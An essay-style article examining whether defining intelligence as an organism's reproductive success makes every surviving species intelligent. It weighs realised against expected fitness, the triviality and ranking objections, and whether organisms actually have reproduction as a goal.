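# Defining utility as reproductive success: does it make every surviving species intelligent?

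## Reproductive success as the goal of an intelligent agent

Under the fitness definition of intelligence, intelligence is success at achieving goals, and the goal of a living thing is the reproductive success of its lineage. Versions of this definition have come from robotics, neuroscience and plant biology. Its main difficulty is that every species alive today, including bacteria and mosses, has reproduced successfully, so the definition seems to make all of them intelligent. Critics object that "intelligent" would then mean little more than "not extinct". Some defenders amend the definition to exclude bacteria, while others accept that all life is intelligent.

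### Agents, policies and fitness

An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. A simple example is the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which can swim towards sugar. It swims in short, fairly straight runs, and between runs it tumbles and sets off in a new direction. Receptors on its surface bind sugar, and the chemistry inside the cell responds to how much the amount bound has changed over the last few seconds. If the amount is rising, the cell tends to swim for longer before it next tumbles. As a result, it drifts towards the sugar over many runs, even though it cannot steer.

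An agent's policy is the full rule by which it turns what it has sensed into what it does. The bacterium's policy is the link between sugar and tumbling. In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) describe every kind of agent this way. The environment sends the agent a perception, the agent sends back an action, and the policy gives the probability of each possible action given all the perceptions and actions so far. An agent can fit this description without having a brain or achieving good results.

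Judging a policy requires a goal. A utility function expresses the goal by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that serve the goal better. A utility function could score the bacterium by the sugar it absorbs, but the fitness definition scores it by its descendants, so sugar matters only because a well-fed cell is more likely to divide.

A lineage is an organism together with its descendants, or a line of populations in which each descends from the last. Its reproductive success can mean two quantities. Realised fitness is the number of descendants that an organism or lineage actually leaves. Expected fitness is the average number that an organism of a given kind would leave in a given environment. Suppose that bacteria that swim towards sugar have a 60% chance of dividing in two before they die, and that otherwise identical bacteria that swim at random have a 40%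 chance. Expected fitness, counted in daughter cells, is 1.2 for the sugar-seekers and 0.8 for the random swimmers. After ten generations, a hundred sugar-seekers would have about 620 descendants on average, and a hundred random swimmers about 11. But the realised fitness of a single cell is either two or zero, so a random swimmer that bumps into sugar can leave two daughters while a sugar-seeker carried away by a current leaves none.

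Legg and Hutter illustrate the same gap with a game. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. The player keeps the note after a "Yes" and loses it after a "No". By the thirteenth round any sensible player is answering "Yes", but the questioner secretly plans to shoot the player for giving that answer in that round. A less intelligent player who hadn't spotted the pattern might answer "No" and live. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence lies in choosing the actions most likely to succeed given what the agent knows, whether or not they do succeed. By that reasoning, a fitness definition should use expected fitness rather than survival to date, which reflects realised fitness.

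### From success at goals to success at reproduction

The fitness definition takes two steps, and the first does not mention reproduction. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) started from some 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Three features kept recurring. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent interacting with an environment, it relates to the agent's ability to succeed at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different objectives and environments. Legg and Hutter condensed these into one sentence, "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments," which they also turned into a mathematical formula. The sentence does not list learning or reasoning, because an agent without such abilities would fail in many environments anyway, and it does not specify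 what the agent's goals are.

The second step specifies the goal. In *Intelligence, Cognition, and Language of Green Plants* (2016), Anthony Trewavas, a plant biologist at the University of Edinburgh, applied the survey's three features to wild plants. He wrote that they interact with their environment through competition and other signals, both living and non-living, that their goal is fitness, "with seed number as a fitness proxy", and that fitness depends on how skilfully each plant adapts to its environment over its life cycle. According to Trewavas, plants that cope with competition and stress more flexibly, more reliably, faster or with fewer resources are fitter and "on this basis" more intelligent.

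Making reproductive success the goal also narrows the test. Legg and Hutter ask how an agent would do with different objectives and in different environments, whereas Trewavas's plant has one objective and has to meet it where it grows. Trewavas compares individuals, which is informative because two plants in the same field can leave very different numbers of seeds. The standard becomes a problem when someone applies it to whole species and asks only whether they have survived.

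James Albus, an engineer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, had taken both steps 25 years earlier. His *Outline for a Theory of Intelligence* (Albus, 1991) defined intelligence as the ability to act appropriately in an uncertain environment, and appropriate action as whatever raises the probability of success. Designers and operators set the ultimate goal of a machine. For living creatures, Albus wrote, "the ultimate goal is gene propagation", and natural selection determines what counts as success. He deliberately included very simple systems because he wanted a scale that would run from a thermostat to Einstein. In his account, a creature's place on that scale depends on its computing power, the sophistication of its algorithms, and the information and values in its memory, not on how many offspring it has.

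A similar definition replaces reproduction with self-maintenance. Steels (1995), in *When are robots intelligent autonomous agents?*, related intelligence to whether a system's behaviour helps maintain the system, and added that behaviour becomes more intelligent when the system can create and use representations. Like Albus, Steels did not base higher degrees of intelligence on success alone.

In the book *Birth of Intelligence*, the neuroscientist Daeyeol Lee of Johns Hopkins University defines intelligence as life's ability to solve complex problems in a variety of environments "for its self-replication". Ben Dickson reviewed the book for The Next Web in *AI must have its own goals to be truly intelligent* (2021). Dickson wrote that, according to Lee's definition, every species that has survived over time and reproduced is intelligent, from bacteria and trees to humans, and did not object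 to this conclusion.

### Why the proposal attracts people

According to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Defining intelligence a talk with Daeyeol Lee* (2023), Lee told a student audience that most people agree that intelligence is the ability to solve complex problems in an uncertain and changing environment. Lee asked "who decides what solution is a good solution?" and answered that better solutions are those that maximise the rate of replication. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Q&A* (2020), Lee had already said that without this constraint there are no objective criteria for calling a solution intelligent.

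Legg and Hutter point out in *Universal Intelligence* that an experimenter cannot explain to an animal what its goal is and has to guide it with rewards such as food. The experimenter may also design the test around human senses, although rats, for example, learn some relationships much more easily by smell. Reproduction does not need an experimenter to set a goal or design a test, since bacteria were dividing or failing to divide long before anyone could test them.

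In one of Lee's examples, the parasitic worm *Leucochloridium paradoxum* makes the snails it infects more likely to sit in exposed, sunny places where birds eat them. This harms the snail but helps the worm, which needs a bird as its next host to reproduce. Lee therefore credits the intelligence behind the snail's movements to the worm. Observers could disagree about whether the snail's behaviour was clever, but counting descendants settles the question once we specify whose descendants to count.

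The proposal also avoids taking humans as the standard. *Aspects of plant intelligence (ii)* (Trewavas, 2026), part of a long dispute over whether plants are intelligent, points out that IQ tests work for one species out of eight million or more. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) describes the human standard as circular, because people measure a species' success by its technology and culture, which are products of human intelligence, and then conclude that intelligence is the key to success. Klotz suggests measuring how long a lineage persists before extinction, because this applies to all living things in the same way.

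Klotz, though, does not equate intelligence with persistence, but keeps the term "general intelligence" for flexible thinking across many kinds of problem and observes that the longest-lasting lineages have nothing like it. Cyanobacteria have existed for roughly 2.7 to 3.5 billion years and horseshoe crabs for more than 450 million, against some 300,000 years for *Homo sapiens*. Trewavas infers from the long survival of life that life is intelligent, while Klotz infers from much the same record that a lineage can last very well without general intelligence. The record cannot settle this disagreement, because they use the word "intelligence" differently. Klotz also concedes that the choice of measure is "not value-free", since one could instead compare species by geographic range, biomass or ecological impact. This somewhat weakens Lee's argument, because an observer still chose reproduction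 as the measure of intelligence, even though organisms reproduce without any observer's help.

Reproduction is measurable, since a botanist can count seeds and a microbiologist can count cells. But the result depends on the time span, which someone has to choose before the fitness definition yields a number. Legg and Hutter compare two agents that collect rewards over repeated cycles. One quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle. The other spends 80 cycles exploring, at an average of 0.2, and earns 1.0 per cycle from then on. After 100 cycles the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 cycles the explorer leads by 936 to 900. The ranking of lineages can also change with the time span. Trewavas's seed count covers at most one plant's lifetime, while Klotz's persistence covers hundreds of millions of years, so a plant could do well by the first measure and belong to a lineage that does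 badly by the second.

### The triviality objection

The charge that the fitness definition is empty, the triviality objection, runs as follows:

1. An agent is intelligent to the degree that it achieves its goals.
2. The goal of a living thing is the reproductive success of its lineage.
3. Every species alive today comes from an unbroken line of ancestors that reproduced, so its lineage has achieved that goal so far.
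4. Therefore every species alive today is intelligent.
5. Therefore, to call a living species intelligent is to say only that it has not gone extinct.

The third line is the least controversial. Aeon's *Why intelligence exists only in the eye of the beholder* makes the same point, that every living species is our equal in the "success game" simply because it still exists. A defender has more room to object elsewhere, by denying that organisms have reproduction as their goal or by insisting on expected fitness, which a record of survival does not directly show. A defender can also object that the argument starts with degrees of intelligence but concludes that every surviving species is intelligent, without specifying how much success is enough.

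Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote the goal-based definition, raises the worry in passing in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), while discussing what superintelligent programs might want. Hutter imagines virtual worlds whose inhabitants are programs competing for limited computing resources. Programs with the goal of acquiring those resources spread and the others perish, until the population consists mostly of competitors. In worlds that evolution shapes in this way, Hutter writes, the ability to survive and replicate is "a key trait of intelligence", but it is not enough to characterise intelligence, since bacteria are also good at it and are "not very intelligent". Hutter adds that a peaceful world under a single government, or one with a single inhabitant, would need quite a different definition, and then recommends the one that requires success in a wide range of environments.

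Hutter's remark is a counterexample that persuades only those who already agree that bacteria are not very intelligent. Hutter does not argue for this, and a little later the article ranks humans above dogs and dogs above worms "even if we cannot pinpoint exactly why". Trewavas, who writes that life itself is intelligent, would reject the example. The numbered argument is harder for Trewavas to dismiss, because it does not depend on any assumption about how clever bacteria are. It is that the word "intelligent" no longer distinguishes one surviving species from another.

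A separate objection, the ranking objection, concerns degrees of intelligence. If more descendants mean more intelligence, then prolific simple organisms rank above clever ones. Legg and Hutter noticed this in *Universal Intelligence* while discussing how to validate a test of animal intelligence. A test for children can be checked against later success at school. If the equivalent for animals were survival or total offspring, they remark, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. A defender could escape the triviality objection by treating intelligence purely as a matter of degree, but would then face the ranking objection.

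Both objections concern what the bacterium is doing when it swims towards sugar. Its behaviour is an adaptive response, meaning a reaction to a stimulus that tends to help survival or reproduction, whether or not the organism has learned anything. Dickson's review describes such movements in single cells as static behaviour that the genes encode directly. Learning is a lasting change in an individual's behaviour caused by its own experience, as when a bird that has found food in one garden returns there the next day. Albus did not think intelligence required learning, and allowed that many creatures behave intelligently by instinct alone. Trewavas goes further and treats adaptive behaviour as intelligent, from a zebra running away from a lion to an amoeba that eats a cyst and rejects a grain of sand of the same size. Many other people would call the bird's behaviour intelligent but not the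 bacterium's. But if the two leave equally many descendants, the fitness definition gives them the same score, so it is unclear whether it can distinguish intelligent behaviour from an adaptive response.

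## Is "surviving species are intelligent" true by definition?

The triviality objection resembles an older complaint about evolutionary theory. In 1864 Herbert Spencer summed up natural selection as the survival of the fittest, and opponents have long replied that this amounts to "the survivors survive". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, biologists often strengthened the complaint by defining fitness as the rate of reproduction. C. H. Waddington, for example, wrote in 1968 that the fittest individuals are those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation". On that definition, the claim that fitter organisms leave more offspring is a tautology, so no observation could count against it.

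The same thing happens if we replace "fit" with "intelligent". If an intelligent species is by definition one that is still reproducing, then "all surviving species are intelligent" cannot be false. Biologists need fitness to explain why some organisms leave more offspring than others, which a tautology cannot do, but a definition of intelligence does not have to explain survival. "All bachelors are unmarried" is also true by definition, and "bachelor" is still a useful word because many men are married. Similarly, "intelligent" would still distinguish living species from extinct ones such as the dodo, but it would not distinguish crows from mosses, because both are still reproducing.

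### Fitness as a disposition

One way to avoid the tautology is to define fitness by how well an organism's traits solve the "design problems" that its environment sets. This is close to Lee's idea that intelligence solves complex problems for the sake of self-replication. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this definition of fitness helps little, because nobody can count the design problems or measure how fully an organism has solved them, and taken literally, they are all parts of the single problem of leaving more descendants. Lee's definition faces a similar difficulty. "Solves problems" adds nothing to "reproduces" if a problem counts as solved only when the solver leaves more descendants. But if some solutions count regardless of descendants, reproduction is no longer the whole standard.

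Most philosophers of biology prefer a reply that Robert Brandon, Susan Mills and John Beatty put forward in the late 1970s. They treated fitness as a disposition, like fragility. A glass can be fragile even if it never breaks. *Fitness and the Twins* (Sober, 2020) re-examines the usual illustration, a story by Michael Scriven from 1959. Lightning kills one of two identical twins, and the other has a large family. The twins were equally able to survive and reproduce, so on this view they were equally fit, even though only one had children. One organism is fitter than another in a given environment if it has a better than even chance of leaving more offspring. Since the fitter organism can leave fewer through bad luck, "the fitter organism left more offspring" is no longer true by definition.

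For the fitness definition, the equivalent change is to replace realised fitness with expected fitness. If 1,000 lineages act at random and each has a one-in-two chance of dying out in every generation, then on average 500 are left after one generation, 250 after two, and about one after ten. There is a 62% chance that at least one lasts ten generations. If only one does, someone who didn't know about the other 999 might look for a reason for its success. Realised fitness gives the survivor a high score and the others zero, so its luck counts as intelligence. Expected fitness gives all 1,000 the same score, because they followed the same policy and had the same chances.

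Now suppose that ten of the 1,000 lineages have a better policy, which gives them a 90% chance of surviving each generation. On average, three or four of those ten will last ten generations, along with about one of the other 990. A lineage that lasts that long probably has the better policy, but it may just have been lucky. Survival is then evidence of intelligence rather than the same thing as intelligence, so "surviving species are intelligent" could be false.

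Real lineages have lasted much longer than ten generations, so luck is a poor explanation for their survival. A lineage that never branched and had a one-in-1,000 chance of dying out in each generation would have less than one chance in 10^434 of lasting a million generations. A defender can therefore argue that the ancestors of today's species must have been very good at reproducing in their environments. But this applies to bacteria as much as to crows. Using expected fitness removes luck from the score, but a simple organism that reproduces reliably still scores high.

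### Later criticism of expected fitness

Philosophers have since found it hard to define expected fitness precisely. In an example from Brandon, one organism has two offspring every year, while another alternates between one and three. Both average two. If each generation lasts a year and the parents then die, the first organism has 1,024 descendants after ten generations and the second has only 243, because the first line grows fourfold every two years and the second only threefold. Having more offspring can also lead to fewer descendants, as when a bird hatches so many chicks that they all starve, even though the same food would have kept a smaller brood alive.

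Brandon's solution was to start from the average number of offspring and subtract a correction:

A = Σ P(Q) × Q − f(E, σ²)

Here Q is a possible number of offspring, P(Q) is its probability, E is the environment and σ² is the variance in the number of offspring. Brandon left the function f open because it differs from case to case. In some populations with low average fitness, higher variance is an advantage. In 1989 Beatty and Finsen (formerly Mills) showed that the correction also has to account for skew (how lopsided the spread of offspring numbers is). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the list of corrections is probably endless, because competitors evolve a counter-strategy to every way of leaving more offspring. It concludes that Brandon's formula is a set of ways to measure fitness rather than a definition of it.

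Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey proposed a single formula in 2013. It covers every line of descent that might start from an individual, and it measures growth over an unlimited number of generations. With a sum in place of their integral, it is:

F = exp( lim t→∞ (1/t) × Σ Pr(ω) × ln φ(ω, t) )

Here ω is one possible line of descent, Pr(ω) is its probability and φ(ω, t) is its size at time t. In Brandon's example, F is 2 for the steady breeder and √3, or about 1.73, for the other, so the formula ranks them correctly. But F is zero if every possible line of descent eventually dies out. If the Earth becomes uninhabitable and nothing escapes, a definition of intelligence based on F would give crows, mosses and people a score of zero. A defender could choose a shorter period, but rankings can depend on the period, as Legg and Hutter's example of the quick agent and the explorer showed.

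Sober questions whether the twins have to be equally fit at all. In Sober's view, the theory of natural selection is about the fitness of traits, such as running speed, and does not cover the fitness of particular individuals. Some philosophers add that nobody can discover an individual's fitness and that it would predict nothing, while others reply that biologists sometimes study individuals to estimate the fitness of a trait. If Sober is right, evolutionary theory does not supply the number needed to measure a particular crow's intelligence under the fitness definition. A defender can use the average for organisms of the same kind, but then has to choose the kind. The choice affects the result, because a human on a mountaintop in a thunderstorm has worse prospects than humans in general.

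Dispositions also explain little by themselves. "The sugar dissolved because it is soluble" is informative only once we know what makes sugar molecules dissolve. Similarly, "the species survived because it was intelligent" would explain little without an account of how its members sense, remember and choose, which the fitness definition doesn't provide.

### Survivors, rankings and agents without offspring

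If the test for intelligence is realised fitness, every living species passes, which is the triviality objection. If the test is expected fitness, the natural pass mark is replacement. For species that reproduce by dividing in two, this means an average of one surviving daughter per parent, counting a parent's death as the end of its own line. For species that breed sexually, it means an average of two surviving young per pair. This version does distinguish between living species, because some of them fail. Chimpanzee numbers are falling because people hunt chimpanzees and clear their forests, so the average pair does not replace itself. The test would therefore wrongly class chimpanzees as unintelligent, while rats in a growing town would pass.

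Treating intelligence as a matter of degree leads to the ranking objection. A bacterium that divides every 20 minutes divides 72 times in a day, so if nothing limited its growth, it would have 2^72, or about 5 × 10^21, descendants. A human couple might have two or three children in a lifetime.

In practice the bacteria soon run out of food, so the real gap is much smaller. In a population of constant size, whether of bacteria or humans, parents on average just replace themselves, so all such populations tie if we count replacements per generation, no matter what their members can do. When scores do differ, it is often because one population has more room to grow. For example, rabbits that have just reached an island without predators would score above a stable population of elephants. The ranking objection therefore does not depend on the enormous figure for bacteria, since even realistic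 figures do not measure what people mean by intelligence.

Expected fitness also depends on many things besides behaviour. Desmond and Haslam, in *What is intelligent life?*, point out that grasses have flourished in very different environments without planning anything, and that planarian worms can regrow any part of their bodies. A thick seed coat can raise a plant's expected fitness as much as a better response to drought. To measure how much a policy contributes, we would have to compare different policies in the same kind of body, as with the two groups of otherwise identical bacteria in the sugar example.

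Agents without offspring cause a different problem. A childless mathematician has a realised fitness of zero, despite being intelligent. Using expected fitness instead helps if the mathematician wanted children and was unlucky, but not if childlessness follows reliably from the agent's body or choices. Mules, for instance, can learn and remember a route, but they are nearly always sterile, so their expected fitness is close to zero.

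Inclusive fitness solves part of this problem. It also counts an organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by how closely they are related. A worker honeybee rarely breeds, but it helps to raise sisters that may become queens, so its inclusive fitness can be high. Suppose the mathematician pays for childcare, which allows a sister to have one more child. People share about a quarter of their genes by descent with a niece or nephew and half with a child of their own, so the sister's extra child counts as half a child. The theorems still add nothing unless they help relatives to reproduce, and a mathematician with no living relatives again has a fitness of zero.

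A chess computer has no genes or relatives, so it cannot count as intelligent if utility means inclusive fitness. Albus avoided this problem by letting designers set the goals of machines and reserving gene propagation for living things. A chess computer can then be intelligent, but its score and a crow's measure success at different goals, so comparing them would require another standard.

### Genes, organisms and species as agents

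The triviality objection is about species, whereas people usually call individuals intelligent. Every living animal comes from an unbroken line of ancestors that reproduced, but many animals die without reproducing. A female cod can lay millions of eggs, and almost all of the young die before they can breed. The fitness definition is therefore not trivial if the agent is the individual fish, because it counts most cod as failures, even though cod as a species have succeeded so far.

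According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have ascribed fitness to genes, organisms, families, populations and even species. The choice of whose reproductive success to count matters because a gene can spread while harming its carrier's reproduction. In house mice, a stretch of chromosome called the t haplotype can pass to about 90% of a male carrier's offspring instead of the usual half, although males with two copies are sterile. Utility measured by copies of the haplotype can therefore be high even though utility measured by offspring is zero for a male with two copies. It is also hard to describe a stretch of chromosome as an agent that senses its surroundings and follows a policy.

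The interests of individuals and their species can also conflict. The psychologist Robert Sternberg defines "adaptive intelligence" as intelligence that serves biological adaptation. In *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence* (2019), he treats the difference between threats to the species and threats to a person's own genes as unimportant, because his argument is mainly about dangers to both, such as climate change. But another of his examples, antibiotic overuse, shows how the two can differ. A patient who takes antibiotics for every minor infection may recover slightly sooner, but the habit makes the drugs less effective for everyone. The habit could then be intelligent for the patient and unintelligent for the species.

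The psychologist Jonathan Schull treated the species as the agent. In *Are species intelligent?* (1990), he argued that plant and animal species process information in such a complex and integrated way that it may be scientifically useful to consider them intelligent. His argument rests on an analogy between learning and evolution. Just as an animal tries various actions and repeats the ones that bring rewards, a species produces various kinds of offspring, and the kinds that reproduce best become more common.

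Schull compared species with intelligent animals using Sewall Wright's "adaptive landscape", an imaginary map on which each location stands for a combination of traits and the height of the ground shows how fit organisms with that combination are. Natural selection tends to move a population uphill, but the population can get stuck on a low hill when a higher one lies across a valley. Schull argued that species compare "very favorably" with intelligent animals, both in what they achieve and in how they achieve it. Schull attributed this partly to selection acting between local populations and between whole species as well as between individuals, and to the development of individuals interacting with the evolution of the species.

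Schull's argument bases a species' intelligence on how it acquires its adaptations, not on whether it survives, so a species could have been intelligent and still have died out. Nearly every species would qualify as intelligent, since nearly every species evolves by natural selection, but this conclusion depends on facts about evolution that might have been otherwise.

An obvious objection is that a species has no nervous system. Schull replied that it "seems both vitalistic and anthropocentric" to object on these grounds until someone identifies what is special about nervous systems (quoted in a 2010 blog post also called *Are species intelligent?*). Vitalism is the belief that living things contain something that physics and chemistry cannot explain. Schull bet that intelligence would turn out to depend on how a system processes information and develops adaptations, whatever the system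 is made of.

Behavioral and Brain Sciences (1990) printed more than twenty commentaries alongside Schull's article. Their titles range from Michael Ghiselin's "Are libraries intelligent?" and James Kalat's "Analogy without homology" to "Why would we ever doubt that species are intelligent?". Schull's reply had the subtitle "Not a yes or no question". The comparison with libraries is a useful test of his idea. A library holds a great deal of information but does nothing with it, whereas natural selection changes which genes are common in a species, and those genes affect how its members behave. But a species' genetic adaptations take generations, and it has nothing like the link between receptors and swimming that lets a single bacterium respond to sugar within seconds.

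Richard Watson of the University of Southampton has since applied the analogy to evolution itself. *Is evolution more intelligent than we thought?* (2015) reports his argument that evolution can learn from previous experience. Theories of learning show how small improvements can lead a system to behave intelligently, and natural selection also produces small improvements. But if the intelligence belongs to evolution, the survival of cod is evidence about the process that produced them and does not show that cod are intelligent.

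Sternberg wrote a commentary on Schull titled "Of cockroaches as kings" and returned to cockroaches in the 2019 article. Cockroaches have existed for roughly 300 million years, so they are highly adaptive at the species level, but Sternberg does not place them among the more intelligent species. The ranking objection therefore still applies when intelligence is assigned to species instead of individuals. The triviality objection also becomes harder to avoid, because the failures of individual cockroaches no longer count.

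### Extinction by asteroid

*Tyrannosaurus rex* died out about 66 million years ago, after an asteroid struck what is now Mexico. If intelligence means having survived so far, the species lost its intelligence when its last member died, although the impact had not made its hunting methods less clever. *T. rex* was never intelligent if the definition instead requires having descendants today, even though it hunted and bred successfully for many thousands of generations.

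Expected fitness gives a more sensible answer if we specify the environment. The policy of *T. rex* scored well before the impact and badly in the cold and darkness that followed. But this makes intelligence depend heavily on where an animal is. Desmond and Haslam describe California ground squirrels that freeze when they sense danger, which hides them from predators that notice movement. The squirrels also freeze in front of cars. A squirrel's expected fitness falls when it steps onto a road, but it would be odd to say the squirrel has become less intelligent. Legg and Hutter's definition avoids this problem by judging an agent across a wide range of environments.

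Sternberg discusses the original Superman story, in which the people of Krypton ignore a scientist's warning that their planet is about to explode, and everyone except the scientist's son dies. Sternberg argues that letting themselves die this way was contrary to any definition of intelligence as adaptation, whatever they would have scored on an intelligence test. *T. rex* had no such warning and could not have used one. Only the people of Krypton could have chosen a better policy with the information they had. Extinction alone therefore does not show whether a species was intelligent, and neither does survival.

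### Which versions are trivial

Whether the fitness definition is trivial depends on whether it uses realised or expected fitness, and on whether it sets a pass mark or measures degrees. For species, the results are as follows:

| Version of the definition | Is "every living species is intelligent" true by definition? | Verdicts that seem wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Realised fitness, with survival so far as the pass mark | Yes | Mosses pass along with crows, and *T. rex* passes until it dies out |
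| Realised fitness, as a matter of degree | No, unless any score above zero counts as intelligent | Lucky lineages and prolific simple organisms score highly |
| Expected fitness, with replacement as the pass mark | No | Chimpanzees fail while their numbers fall |
| Expected fitness, as a matter of degree | No, unless any score above zero counts as intelligent | Stable populations tie, and fast-growing ones come out ahead |

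Only the version that makes survival the threshold for intelligence is trivial as it stands. The two versions that measure degrees become nearly trivial if any success is enough for intelligence, because every living species has some members that can reproduce. Otherwise, the objection is that the definition gives the wrong result for particular organisms. A defender can reject the usual judgments about those organisms, for example by insisting that a fast-growing colony of bacteria is more intelligent than a stable population of elephants. That is hard to believe, but it is not trivial, because it ranks some living things above others.

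## Do organisms have reproduction as their goal?

The triviality objection relies on the premise that a living thing's goal is the reproductive success of its lineage. Natural selection explains why organisms have traits that helped their ancestors reproduce, but it does not follow that organisms aim at reproduction. If they do not, the premise is false, and the argument does not show that every surviving species is intelligent.

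### Adaptations that misfire

In the 1980s the anthropologist Donald Symons argued that natural selection has given people many specific desires, such as those for food and sex, but no general desire to leave as many descendants as possible. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides extended the point to all organisms, which they described as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is a trait that spread because it raised the fitness of the organisms that had it. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, they explain that selection cannot "see" an individual in a specific situation and tailor its behaviour to it. Selection only makes traits more or less common according to how they affected reproduction in the past.

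Taste is the main example in Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007). Fifty thousand years ago sugar and fat were scarce, so a taste for them led people to the food they most needed. Both are now cheap in rich countries, where the same taste leads people to overeat. Yudkowsky argues that nobody who deliberately maximised fitness would eat a cookie unless they were starving. The LessWrong Wiki adds that if taste buds worked to maximise fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious.

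In a more extreme case, reported in 1983, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz found male jewel beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny with small bumps on the glass, much like a female's wing covers but far larger. The males stayed on the bottles until the researchers pulled them off, and one stayed even while ants attacked it. Approaching large, brown, shiny objects had been a good way to find a female until people began to throw bottles out of cars.

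A defender can reply that a mistake does not show that the goal is missing. Someone who drinks petrol, thinking it is water, still wants water. Perhaps the beetle wants offspring and mistakes the bottle for a female. But the drinker would stop after the first mouthful, whereas the beetles kept trying when mating failed.

Contraception is harder to explain as a mistake, because people use it knowing that it prevents pregnancy. Some use it to space out births, which might help more of their children to survive. Those who use it to remain childless are acting against their own reproductive success, and they usually do remain childless. The desire for sex raised fitness when sex regularly led to children, and people still have that desire now that they can have sex without conceiving.

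According to the essay *Willpower, Human and Machine*, evolution gave animals drives, such as hunger and lust, and animals work out for themselves how to satisfy them. Evolution supplied the author's hunger, for example, but the author worked out that there was Swiss cheese in the fridge. If we judge intelligence by how well people satisfy their own desires, a couple who use contraception have solved a problem, whereas the fitness definition counts the same behaviour as a failure.

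Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, tries to explain both the drives of organisms and their overall goal. According to Menezes, evolved organisms have an implicit utility function, the persistence of their species, whereas a chess program has an explicit one chosen by its designer. Pain, hunger, loneliness and lust are rough guides that evolved because they served this implicit goal. Menezes also warns against assuming that every intelligent system aims to keep existing, since only evolution gives a system that aim.

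Menezes calls the goal of persistence "almost tautological", because replicators that succeed continue and the others go extinct. That would be true whatever the individual replicators were pursuing, so it cannot show that persistence is the goal of any of them. An animal's drives are a better guide to what it will do next than a goal of persistence.

### Treating organisms as if they maximised fitness

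Biologists nevertheless often describe organisms as if they were trying to maximise their fitness, and this can predict behaviour well. A honeybee queen mates with many males, so most of the workers in a hive are half-sisters. A gene in one worker has a one-in-four chance of also being in a son of the queen, but only a one-in-eight chance of being in a half-sister's son. A worker that maximised its inclusive fitness would therefore prevent its half-sisters from breeding and help raise the queen's sons. In 1989 Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher confirmed that workers destroy other workers' eggs much more often than the queen's.

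The prediction does not require the bee to know anything about genes. "The bee does not really want anything," writes the philosopher Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, because its nervous system is too simple and its behaviour too rigid. Okasha distinguishes three contexts in which people attribute goals to organisms:

- **Processes with an endpoint.** Biologists such as Ernst Mayr said that a salmon's journey has the goal of reaching the stream where it hatched, and that a bacterium's movement has the goal of reaching more oxygen. Okasha suspects that such processes may have little in common except that they remind people of deliberate action.
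- **Behaviour that a mental representation causes.** The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed a test for this. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then conditions it to dislike the food. If the rat goes on pressing, it is acting out of habit. If it stops, its behaviour depended on wanting the outcome.
- **Evolutionary explanation.** Biologists treat an organism as a rational agent with the goal of maximising fitness in order to explain why a behaviour evolved. They are not describing what causes the behaviour in the animal at the time.

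This distinction exposes a weakness in the triviality argument. Its opening premise, that an agent is intelligent to the degree that it achieves its goals, is most plausible when the agent itself represents and pursues those goals. The premise that living things have reproduction as their goal is plausible mainly as an evolutionary explanation. If "goal" changes meaning between the two premises, the conclusion does not follow. A defender can answer that Legg and Hutter's definition needs only a utility function, which the agent does not have to represent. The argument is then valid, but only because someone other than the organism has supplied the goal.

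Even as a metaphor, fitness can be an organism's goal only if the organism has what Okasha calls unity of purpose, which means that its traits all evolved because they contributed to its fitness. An ant infected with a liver fluke lacks this unity. It forages as usual by day, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where it is more likely to be eaten by a sheep, which the fluke needs to enter to complete its life cycle. Genes can also disrupt the unity from within, as the t haplotype does in mice and a sperm-killing variant of the X chromosome does in the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*. A biologist who assumed that all the traits of these animals serve the animals' own reproduction would misunderstand them. Okasha argues that such cases are exceptions, because most organisms have evolved ways of suppressing conflict between their genes, and that the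 metaphor therefore captures a real pattern in nature.

The Oxford biologist Alan Grafen has tried to prove that the pattern follows from natural selection. He starts with the Price equation, which in its simplest form is:

Δp = Cov(w, p) / w̄

Here p is the frequency of a gene variant in an individual, w is the individual's number of offspring, w̄ is the population's average number of offspring, and Δp is the change in the variant's frequency in the population from one generation to the next. Suppose half of a population of asexual organisms carry the variant and leave three offspring each, while the other half leave one each. The covariance of p and w is 0.5 and w̄ is 2, so the variant's frequency rises by 0.25, from 50% to 75%.

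The other half of Grafen's proof is an imaginary agent that chooses the available trait that maximizes some quantity, which Grafen calls the "maximand". He then links the two halves. If every individual has the best available trait, selection changes no gene frequencies, and no available alternative would spread if it appeared. Conversely, if selection changes no gene frequencies and no available alternative would spread, every individual has the best available trait. When individuals differ in how well they do, gene frequencies change according to the genes' covariance with the maximand.

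These links do not guarantee that a population will reach the best available trait. For example, selection can maintain the sickle-cell gene where malaria is common, because one copy gives some protection against malaria. But each child of two people with one copy has a one-in-four chance of inheriting two copies and having sickle-cell disease. The gene's frequency can stay constant while some people continue to be born with the disease. Even where a population does reach the optimum, Grafen's result justifies treating its members as if they maximised fitness, but does not show that they have fitness as a goal in the sense that Dickinson tests for.

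### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

If an organism has a goal whenever it appears to pursue one, we need to restrict which goals we allow. For any agent, we can write a utility function that assigns 1 to what the agent actually does and 0 to anything else. A moth that circles a lamp until it dies then gets a perfect score, and so does a stone that rolls down a hill.

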